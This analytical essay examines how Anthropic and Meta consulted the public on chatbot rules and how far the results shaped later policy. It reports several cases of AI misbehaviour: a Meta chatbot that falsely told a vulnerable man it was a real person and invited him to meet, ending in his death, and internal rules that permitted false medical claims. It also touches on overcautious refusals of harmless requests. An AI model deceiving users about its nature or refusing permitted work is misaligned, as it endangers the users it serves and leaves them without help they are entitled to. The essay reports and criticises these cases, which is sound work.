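| Impartiality | Be unbiased and reflect all sides | Give balanced information on contested political questions, without false balance where the evidence is clear |
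| Professional advice | Left out a rule against seeming to give official advice | Help frankly, like a friend who has a doctor's or lawyer's knowledge |
| Emotion | Gave little support to an AI that has emotions | Claude may express any emotions it has where appropriate |
| Obedience | Left out a rule to obey the user | Rejects "blind obedience", including to Anthropic |
| Conflicting aims | Set no priorities | Ranks four aims, with safety first and helpfulness last |

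The 2023 staff list discouraged giving specific professional advice, while the 2026 document criticises overly cautious answers driven by fear of liability. A participant who voted for an accurate, helpful chatbot in 2023 would probably approve of the change.

But Anthropic had other reasons to make this change. Its models had become much more reliable, and people prefer a chatbot that answers their questions. By early 2024 it was already reporting that Claude 3 refused harmless prompts less often than earlier models. The company may also have become stricter elsewhere, because the constitution allows separate, more specific guidelines on subjects such as medical advice. The agreement on impartiality has a similar explanation, since Anthropic sells to people of all political views and wants all of them to trust its product.

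The new text also settles the conflict between keeping to facts and reflecting all sides, which the public's list left open. It calls for balance on disputed questions and plain statements where the evidence is clear. This is a sensible reading of what most participants probably meant, though nobody asked them about it.

Claude must judge other conflicts itself. Lawfare, a legal and national security publication, counts only seven absolute prohibitions and at least fourteen competing values that the model must weigh, such as privacy against the rule of law. The 2023 constitution also left conflicts to the model, but as a side effect of the training method. In 2026 Anthropic chose this approach deliberately because it believes judgement adapts better than rules to new situations. It accepts some loss of transparency and predictability as a result.

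Anthropic dropped the separate disability principle when it replaced its list of principles with a new constitution. The new document's general concern for fair treatment may still serve that principle's purpose, but Claude's constitution no longer contains a line that anyone can trace to the 1,002 participants.

### What Meta promised and what it claims

Meta's statements about the effect of its forums grew more confident between 2023 and 2026. The strongest is in *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, a Transparency Center page that Meta updated in March 2026.

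| When | Who | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Clegg | It was important that people and experts around the world inform decisions on generative AI |
| After the October 2023 forum | Kris Rose of Meta, to Democracy Technologies | "The commitment is very real" |
| April 2024 | Broxmeyer | Teams were reviewing the findings, which "can help plan for future work" |
| 2025 | Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab | Meta would disclose more about how it acted on the results |
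| March 2026 | Meta | The results "helped shape some of the most foundational choices" in its AI products |

Meta had not agreed in advance what it would do with the results, and Democracy Technologies found that some participants were confused about why the company was consulting them. Responding to this criticism, Rose, then Meta's head of governance insights, accepted that people would want to see whether a company was "truly committed to using the results". Meta and Stanford had recognised the problem by 2025, and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab promised to hold calls with participants from every forum since 2022 to tell them what Meta had done in response.

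Meta says its staff receive the survey results and the main themes of the small-group discussions, then work with teams across the company on product and policy decisions. When Meta updated this general account in June 2026, it still named only one product change, mute assist, a form of automatic speech detection in public virtual worlds. Meta says its forum on bullying and harassment in the metaverse "played a direct role" in the decision to offer the tool to people who build worlds on Horizon, its virtual-reality platform. This claim is more useful than most because it connects a particular forum with a particular tool, but Meta doesn't say when it made the decision or whether it had been planning the tool anyway.

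The claims about the chatbot forum are broader. Meta says the 2023 results:

- guided features that tell people about AI activity, such as notifications
- informed its strategy on what chatbots remember
- helped a team of designers and product experts choose a more neutral default for AI agents
- informed its product strategy through participants' concern for vulnerable users.

The first three claims fit the survey results, in which participants favoured disclosure, memory that users know about and inoffensive behaviour by default. The page doesn't name the notifications, describe the neutral default or date any of the decisions. The last claim is harder to check, because concern for vulnerable users apparently came from the discussions, and Stanford's published analysis consists mainly of ratings.

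Meta names no product changes in its accounts of its later forums. Its page on the October 2024 forum, updated 17 months after the event, lists findings that Meta calls "a helpful perspective". Its page on the November 2025 forum reports that participants in India and the United States wanted final approval over an agent's actions and were wary of using agents for risky medical or financial tasks. Meta recommends this forum as a blueprint for the industry. Only four months had passed since the November forum, so it was too early to expect much from it.

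Meta chooses subjects that affect "an entire governance category, not just a single product". It says it designed the 2023 forum to give lasting direction that it could apply to many later decisions. This is reasonable, because participants would be wasting their time on a feature that Meta might drop within a year. But if participants favour principles as broad as openness and user control, Meta can cite them in support of almost any feature that comes with a notice and a settings page.

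### Romance and Meta's in-house rules

Meta's internal rules for chatbots became public in August 2025, when Reuters obtained a document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the chatbots. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it. The document stated that acceptable outputs were not necessarily ideal.

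The rules allowed a chatbot to engage a child in conversations that were "romantic or sensual", though they banned describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman Andy Stone said the examples were mistaken and inconsistent with company policy, and that such conversations should never have been allowed. He said Meta had removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. According to Reuters, the rules still allowed romantic role-play with adults.

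About three-quarters of participants in the 2023 forum had favoured friendly companionship without romance, one of the forum's clearest results. Meta's rule for adults therefore matched a minority view. Stanford had published the result 16 months before the Reuters report. The forum's proposals on romance covered users in general, so they don't show views on romantic conversations with children, but it is hard to believe participants would have been more permissive about those.

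The same document allowed chatbots to give false medical information. Reuters cited an example in which a chatbot could tell someone that healing crystals treat advanced colon cancer, because no policy required the information to be accurate. Most forum participants had wanted chatbots to rely mainly on global authorities such as the World Health Organization. The rule does not directly contradict that preference, because it covers what to tolerate rather than which sources to use. But a company that had built its standards around the participants' answers would probably have noticed the gap.

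After the report, Meta changed its policies for teenagers in three steps:

- At the end of August 2025 it said it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with teenagers, or hold potentially inappropriate romantic conversations with them. It also limited which AI characters they could use.
- In October 2025 it announced controls that would let parents block particular characters or switch off private chats with characters altogether.
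- In January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to AI characters across its apps until a new version was ready. They could still use Meta AI, its general assistant.

These changes brought Meta's treatment of teenagers closer to what forum participants had wanted from chatbots in general. The forum does not appear to have caused them, since Meta had held the results since early 2024 and acted within weeks of a news report that led a US senator to open an investigation. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, also ordered Meta and several other companies to explain how they protect children from harm by companion chatbots.

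### Telling people they are talking to a machine

A second Reuters investigation, published the same day, concerned disclosure. It reported that Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old New Jersey man whose mind had been impaired since a stroke, had been exchanging romantic messages on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot that grew out of a character Meta had launched with the model Kendall Jenner. The chatbot repeatedly told him it was a real person and invited him to an address in New York. He fell on his way there and died of his injuries in March 2025.

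Meta had labelled the account as AI, and the conversation carried a notice that AI had generated the messages. This counted as disclosure under the forum's question about how often a chatbot should say it is a bot, and a single notice at sign-up was the most popular answer in all four countries. But the question was based on the assumption that a chatbot would not later contradict the notice. Reuters found that Meta's standards did not stop chatbots from claiming to be real people or proposing to meet users. Meta declined to comment on the death or to explain why it allowed chatbots to claim to be real.

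The case shows a weakness in the forum's agenda as well as in Meta's conduct. Participants could have debated whether a chatbot may ever deny being a chatbot, which matters more to a confused user than whether reminders appear with every message or every few messages. The forum may well have guided Meta's notifications, as Meta claims, but the notifications still failed to do what participants presumably wanted.

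### Using conversations for advertising

Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's interactions with its AI features to personalise the content and advertisements they see on its platforms (Meta, 2025). The change took effect on 16 December, ten weeks after Meta began notifying people in its apps and by email. The company said that more than a billion people used Meta AI each month, and that users could adjust what they saw through tools such as advertising preferences. It said it would not use conversations about subjects such as religion, health or sexual orientation to choose advertisements.

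Large majorities at the forum supported chatbots using past conversations if people know about it, so Meta could describe using them for advertising as consistent with that result. But participants rated a proposal about giving users better chatbot responses. They did not say whether a conversation about a bad back should lead to advertisements for mattresses. Someone who likes a chatbot that remembers her allergies may dislike one that informs an advertising system, even if she is told about both uses.

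The results on permission are a better guide, although those proposals were about data going from people's online activity to the chatbot, not the reverse. Requiring the user's permission raised support sharply in every country, so Chang and colleagues concluded that people wanted to opt in. Meta notified users but did not ask for permission, and press reports at the time said that users could opt out only by avoiding the AI features.

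Meta's more recent forums also suggest that participants wanted to control what a company infers about them. In 2024 participants preferred to choose actively what an agent remembers. In the November 2025 forum, held a few weeks before the advertising change took effect, participants favoured agents tailored to their culture, but wanted the tailoring to be based on what users tell the agent directly, not on automatic inference from location or language. Cultural tailoring is, however, a narrower question than advertising.

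The change did not initially apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. This exempted Germany and Spain, where forum participants had raised some of the strongest objections to using personal data, but not Brazil or the United States. The exemption probably reflects privacy law rather than the forum, because Meta also exempted Britain and South Korea, where it had held no forum on chatbots, but not the United States, where support for using online activity without asking permission was also below half.

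### What would show influence

A policy that matches what the public said is weak evidence that the public caused it, because companies often want the same things as their customers. For example, OpenAI began testing memory in ChatGPT in February 2024 and let users see and delete what it stored. This was close to the option that participants in Meta's forum liked best, but it came two months before Stanford released the forum's results. Meta would probably have introduced something similar without consulting anyone.

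The strength of a match depends on how likely the company was to make the same decision anyway:

odds of influence after seeing the match = odds before × P(match | influence) / P(match | no influence)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 30% chance that a forum influenced a company's policy on memory. The company would introduce memory with a notice 95% of the time if it listened to the forum, and 85% of the time if it ignored it. Seeing the policy raises the chance of influence to only about 32%. The disability principle in Claude 3 is stronger evidence of influence. Anthropic had not thought of including it in its earlier list, so it was unlikely to have added that subject within months without the experiment. If the chance of adding it was 2% without the experiment's influence and 30% with it, the same starting point of 30% would rise to about 87%. Anthropic's statement that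 the principle came from the experiment raises it further.

By this reasoning, the most informative cases are those in which participants wanted something the company would not otherwise have done. Banning romance for adults or asking permission before using chats for advertising would have been evidence of influence, but Meta did neither. The forum may still have had an effect, since teams may have weighed the results and decided that other considerations mattered more. But it had no visible influence in the cases where influence would have been easiest to see.

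The companies could settle many of these questions by recording, for each result, what they had planned beforehand, what they decided afterwards, when, and why. Participants in Meta's forum rated 38 specific proposals, so Meta could publish a table that marks each one as adopted, rejected or undecided. Anthropic could do the same for the 75 principles of the Public constitution, which would at least explain why it adopted one and not the others. The rejections would be as useful as the adoptions, because a company that lists only the findings it followed can make any consultation look influential.

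Some plans are commercially sensitive, so a company might prefer to let an outside reviewer read dated internal documents and report on them. The arrangements Meta announced in 2025 don't include this. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab says that Meta is supporting a consortium of independent researchers to evaluate the forum data, which will show what participants thought but not what product teams did with it. Meta's staff have the evidence about the product teams. For instance, a note beside the rule on romantic role-play would show whether the people who approved it knew what forum participants had said about romance.

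## How much authority the public had

Neither Anthropic nor Meta promised beforehand to act on the results, and each kept the final say. Even if Anthropic had chosen to adopt all 75 principles, the participants would have had no way to make it do so.

### Four questions to ask

Readers can judge a company's public consultation by asking who chose the question, who can overrule the answer, whether the company must respond publicly, and whether it will consult the public again.

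| Question | Anthropic's experiment | Meta's forums |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the question? | Anthropic chose the subject, and participants wrote most of the rules | Meta chose the topics with Stanford, and participants rated prepared proposals |
| Who could overrule the answer? | Anthropic, for any reason | Meta, for any reason |
| Did the company have to respond in public? | No, though it published the data and named one principle it adopted | No, though it later described its use of the results in general terms |
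| Did the exercise recur? | No, it ran once | Yes, whenever Meta decided to hold another |

Organisers can settle a good deal before anyone votes by choosing the question. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, one of the two questions at Meta's 2024 forum was how AI agents should "provide proactive, personalized experiences for users". Participants could reject particular kinds of personalisation, but the question assumed that agents would be proactive and personal. Anthropic left more open when it invited people to pick rules for a chatbot.

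Anthropic's participants had a lot of control over the Public model and very little over any other. The Public model apparently never reached customers, although Anthropic's invitation could easily have led participants to expect that it would.

In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, the law professor Gilad Abiri (2026) argues that people will accept rules as publicly written only if whoever issues the rules has a duty to consider the public's proposals, and then to adopt them or justify departing from them. Neither company accepted such a duty. Anthropic's published data shows which of the public's principles it left out of Claude 3, but not why. Meta has claimed more influence for its forums than Anthropic has for its process, but it has published less that readers can check.

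Meta has done better at consulting the public repeatedly, with six forums between 2022 and 2025, but it recruited new people each time and usually moved on to a new subject. In CDDRL's summary of the 19 proposals from 2024, none concerned whether Meta had followed the 2023 results. Abiri recommends scheduled dates for amending the rules and a procedure for people to petition for changes and get an answer. Either would let the public return to a subject after the company had lost interest in it.

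### Grading the two programmes

In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) offer a scale for how much power a company or government has handed to a democratic process. They modelled it on the levels engineers use for self-driving cars, where control passes in stages from the driver to the machine.

| Level | What the public process does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, because the organisation decides alone |
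| 1 | Informs a decision that the organisation then makes as it wishes |
| 2 | Produces a complete decision, which takes effect unless the organisation rejects or amends it by a procedure or criteria fixed in advance |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision, unless it proves infeasible |
| 4 | Makes binding decisions, and starts automatically when a set condition arises |
| 5 | Also decides when and how to use such processes, within a system of checks and balances |

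Ovadya and colleagues put Meta's forums at Level 1 and say that Anthropic's experiment "arguably" reached it too. Two of them worked at Meta's AI research lab, but they rated Meta no higher than Anthropic. They credit Anthropic with using one of the public's clauses to train a deployed model, citing its 2025 documentation for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The principle on disability therefore seems to have stayed in use after Claude 3.

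They also explain that the experiment could have reached Level 2 if Anthropic had decided beforehand how it would merge, reword and accept or reject statements. A binding commitment to adopt the result could have taken it to Level 3.

A company can keep a veto and still give the public real authority if it decides in advance what would justify using the veto. Suppose Anthropic had announced that every statement with a consensus score above 0.72 would enter the constitution unless a language model could not follow it. Anthropic would then have had to include the statement about citing sources, which scored 0.91, or say that models could not cite sources reliably. It could still have rejected the principle favouring signs of learning from mistakes, since a chatbot does not learn from its conversations.

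Meta's process was further from Level 2 than Anthropic's. A Level 2 process has to produce something that the organisation can put into effect directly. Anthropic's participants came close to that, but Meta's produced ratings. To turn these into decisions, Meta would have had to announce what level of support counted as approval and what it would do when participants approved two incompatible proposals.

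The levels measure only how much power is transferred to the public. Ovadya and colleagues assess the quality of a process separately, asking, for instance, whether its participants are representative and informed, whether the organisation can bind itself to the outcome, and whether outsiders monitor it. Meta's process transferred no more power than Anthropic's, but it was stronger in that its participants were better informed and could discuss the issues.

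In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, who studied public planning, described public participation as a ladder with eight rungs, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. *Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023) sorts methods of participation by the parts of this ladder, placing surveys under "non participation", consultation under "tokenism", and deliberative approaches under "citizen power". This would put Meta's forum near the top because its participants deliberated, although they had no power over Meta. Arnstein's ladder was about power, so by her standard both Meta's forum and Collective Constitutional AI were consultations.

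Meta lets its Oversight Board, a body of appointed experts, make binding decisions about individual posts, while the forums it designed to represent the public can only advise. Ovadya and colleagues put the board at Level 4 for decisions about posts, because those decisions are binding and the board makes them regularly. They put it at Level 1 for broader policy, where its advice is not binding. They add that Meta did not design the board to be democratically representative.

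A higher level of public authority is not always better. Ovadya and colleagues warn that an organisation could bind itself to a badly made decision if the participants were uninformed or unrepresentative. For example, a company bound to the public's "least scary" principle would have had to keep it until the public reconsidered, even if its model refused to write ghost stories. Anthropic's process had no second round in which the public could reconsider.

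### Legitimacy without power

Critics worry that corporate consultation makes a company's decisions look legitimate while the company still makes them alone. Groves and colleagues, who worked at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that takes no money from technology companies, use the term "participation washing". Between September 2022 and January 2023 they interviewed nine people at commercial AI labs and three outside experts. They concluded that public participation in the labs was piecemeal and "confers no decision-making power to participants". One interviewee recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from the people consulted.

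The interviewees blamed commercial incentives for much of this. Participation took time and money, its value was hard to quantify, and staff often had to present work on fairness as a way to increase revenue. One feared that publishing methods would give away intellectual property. Another said that five years of critical headlines about the industry had not affected share prices or revenue, so public pressure gave companies little reason to change.

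Groves and colleagues sent 47 personal invitations but interviewed only 12 people, many of them chosen because they were already interested in participation. Their interest probably strengthens one finding, because even they could describe few real examples. But the interviews came before the October 2023 programmes, and the finding about secrecy has since held up less well than the one about power. The companies have been more open than the interviews suggested. Anthropic released its votes and its code, and Stanford published detailed results from Meta's forum, including opposition to practices that Meta might have wanted.

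Ovadya and colleagues are more hopeful about companies' incentives to share decisions. They argue that sharing some decisions hurts a company less than complying with new regulation, a breakup by competition authorities, or the loss of public trust. They also think an outside decision can help when disagreement between departments keeps a company from acting. These are good reasons for a company to want the public's approval, but it might get that approval without giving up much control.

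Abiri describes a survey in China which found that following legal forms made government policies seem more legitimate, even when the policy was online censorship and respondents had no promise of rights or independent courts. Fair and respectful treatment had a larger effect. The study concerned law in an authoritarian state, so it can't show how Americans or Brazilians respond to a chatbot survey. But if procedure alone can raise acceptance, a company has a reason to consult people whether or not it plans to listen. Abiri calls consulting people without planning to listen "legitimacy-washing" and warns that it backfires when they come to see the consultation as theatre.

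The accusation that companies consult the public only for appearances doesn't fit Anthropic's experiment well, because Anthropic published data that lets outsiders find statements it left out without explanation. It fits some of Meta's later claims better, because Meta takes credit for listening to the public based on evidence that only its own staff can see.

### A constitution without a political community

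In *Public Constitutional AI*, Abiri (2024) argues that a company cannot give its rules the authority that the word "constitution" suggests, however well it writes them. A national constitution has legitimacy, which he defines as a widespread belief that those in power exercise it rightfully, because the people under it govern themselves and regard the document as theirs. He writes that Anthropic's list of principles came from an internal process and expressed the company's own priorities. He suspects that Anthropic chose the word "constitution" partly to borrow trust from an institution that people already accept, as Meta did when it modelled the Oversight Board on a supreme court.

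He does see some value in a published constitution. It makes the system as a whole less opaque because anyone can read the principles and argue about them, even though nobody can trace exactly why a model gave a particular answer.

Abiri criticizes the list written by Anthropic's staff and describes the public experiment only briefly. The experiment meets part of his criticism, because its participants came from one country and Anthropic did not present their list as universal. But the participants did not act together as a political community. They voted separately, chose no representatives and never saw the finished list as a group, and other Americans had no chance to accept or reject it. Meta's participants came closer in one way, by discussing the questions with people from their own country in their own language. Meta then took their answers to use in products for the whole world.

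Abiri compares chatbots to social media, which gave people far more ways to speak and organise. They still came to ask why a few companies should decide what the public sees. People routinely accept other products whose rules they had no part in writing, but the comparison with social media will become more apt if they come to rely on a few chatbots for information. Abiri defines legitimacy by what people believe, yet he cites no survey of whether chatbot users regard the companies' rules as rightful. Neither Anthropic nor Stanford reported asking participants that question, although it would have been easy to add.

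Abiri proposes that each country write its own AI constitution and require, or strongly encourage, developers to train all frontier models used there on it. He borrows an "hourglass" procedure from scholars of constitution-making, so called because many people take part at the beginning and the end and few in the middle:

1. Schools, public bodies and the media teach people about AI.
2. The public proposes ideas through hearings, citizens' assemblies and online consultations.
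3. A small group of experts, officials and representatives drafts the text in private.
4. The public ratifies the draft, for example by referendum or through an elected body.

Anthropic's experiment resembled the second and third steps. Its participants learned little beforehand and did not ratify the resulting principles. Even a simple vote by the 1,002 participants on the 75 principles would have been useful, because the researchers had merged and reworded statements, and participants could have noticed where this changed the meaning.

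Abiri also suggests building up a set of precedents. Decisions about particular cases would show a model how to apply vague principles, such as being fair or respectful, much as earlier judgments guide a court.

One risk of Abiri's proposal is that a government that can dictate the principles behind every chatbot can also use them to suppress criticism. Ovadya and colleagues also point out that governments may be less democratic than the processes a company could run. Abiri calls his proposal a thought experiment and assumes that Constitutional AI works as its developers say, but the small model that Kyrychenko and colleagues trained did not follow its constitution reliably. If a model ignored a ratified constitution, the public's formal authority would not affect how the model behaved.

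### Decisions that principles do not reach

Even if the public fully controlled a chatbot's principles, it would have no say in what data the developer collects, when models are released, or who owns and profits from the company. Anthropic acknowledges in its paper that its method does not cover organisational or governance decisions, and that the experiment could do harm if it distracted people from those decisions.

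The objection about data is partly about consent. One person Groves and colleagues interviewed thought the public should have a say because someone who posted a picture in 2007 could not have known that a company would train a model on it more than a decade later. Anthropic's paper likewise notes that people whose writing helps train language models usually cannot influence the result. These contributors have a different stake from users, and a representative sample of adults does not single them out.

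Ovadya and colleagues suggest that the moral case for sharing a decision is strongest when the decision affects people other than those who make it, those people can't easily opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify the process. Rules about a chatbot's manners meet these conditions poorly, because a user who finds one chatbot rude can try another. Rules about helping with scams meet them better, since the victims may never have used the chatbot. Decisions about how safe a powerful model must be before its release meet them best, but neither programme asked about those.

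The technical difficulty of such questions was not the only obstacle to public authority over them. Andresen reported that the Collective Intelligence Project's pilot with OpenAI, in which members of the public ranked the risks of AI, would inform how developers test models and the criteria for releasing them. Divya Siddarth, one of the organisation's founders, accepted that ordinary people could not be expected to design those tests. Her co-founder Saffron Huang thought that the public could say what worried them and experts could work out what was possible to test. Andresen described plans, so her account shows a way to divide the work between the public and experts, but not that the ranking changed a release.

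Consultation can less easily address ownership, because a company's directors answer to its shareholders. Some people think directors should, because they believe pursuing profit benefits society most. Ovadya and colleagues reply that this holds only if companies bear the costs they impose on others, which usually requires effective government action. Their answer supports regulation at least as much as corporate forums, and they accept that both are necessary.

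### The case for consulting anyway

People will keep disagreeing about morality, so developers can't wait for agreement before deciding how a chatbot should behave. The philosopher Iason Gabriel argues that they should look for a fair procedure for choosing principles instead. As Anthropic summarises his view, a procedure is fair if it gives no party an arbitrary advantage, and people may accept its outcome even if they dislike some of the resulting principles. Anthropic presents its method as one possible example because every participant had an equal chance to speak and vote.

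That fairly describes how the participants stood towards one another, but it leaves out Anthropic, which designed the process, supplied some of the seed statements, chose where to cut off the list and decided what to do with it. Whether this gave Anthropic an *arbitrary* advantage is debatable. It had a good reason to edit the statements, because it knew which wording worked in training. Apart from owning Claude, it had no comparable reason to be the only judge of whether Claude should adopt them.

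The researchers called the experiment "a small and imperfect part" of the effort needed and acknowledged the responsibility that comes with invoking democratic legitimacy. But they also wrote that members of the public had, as a group, "directed the behavior of a language model". This is true of the experimental model, but readers could easily think it applies beyond that model.

James Fishkin and Alice Siu, two of the researchers behind Stanford's reports on Meta's forums, argue that deliberation gives a company considered opinions, which it cannot get from clicks or complaints. CDDRL's brief on their 2024 results also argues, on grounds of accountability, that people affected by a policy should be able to discuss it and understand the reasons for adopting it, and that this matters more as AI companies become more powerful.

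Meta's forums met half of this standard. Participants discussed the proposals, but Meta kept most of the reasons for its eventual policies private. Fishkin and Siu could not force Meta to explain its decisions, but they could have refused to run the next forum unless Meta responded publicly. Stanford's promise that Meta would disclose more was a step in that direction.

Ovadya and colleagues offer a more practical defence. They argue that organisations have to learn how to share decisions and that trying to do too much at once can backfire, so they would compare companies with their past conduct and with one another rather than with an ideal. By that standard both programmes were an advance, since most developers in 2023 wrote their rules without public involvement. The same reasoning implies that a company should move up the scale as it gains experience, but nothing Meta has published suggests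 that any of its forums went beyond Level 1.

### Later attempts

In a later exercise, in 2025, OpenAI compared answers from participants in 19 countries with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how it wants its models to behave. It reported that participants largely agreed with the document, and it changed some passages where they did not. The Model Spec is public, so readers can see those changes, which is a better response than a general statement that the findings were useful. OpenAI still chose the cases and decided which disagreements deserved a change, so the exercise remained at Level 1.

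The Collective Intelligence Project went on to run Global Dialogues, a recurring series that asks people in many countries about AI. An independent organiser can choose questions that a developer would rather avoid, and ask them again even if the developer dislikes the answers. But it has no product to change, so it depends on companies and governments to act on what it finds.

Meta held its industry-wide forum of November 2025 jointly with other companies. Several sponsors are less likely than one to build the agenda around a particular product, but they may find it easier to ignore the results, because each can leave the response to the others. Participants wanted final approval over an agent's actions, and every company selling agents could act on that finding or reject it. If each sponsor published its decision and its reasons, readers could compare them.
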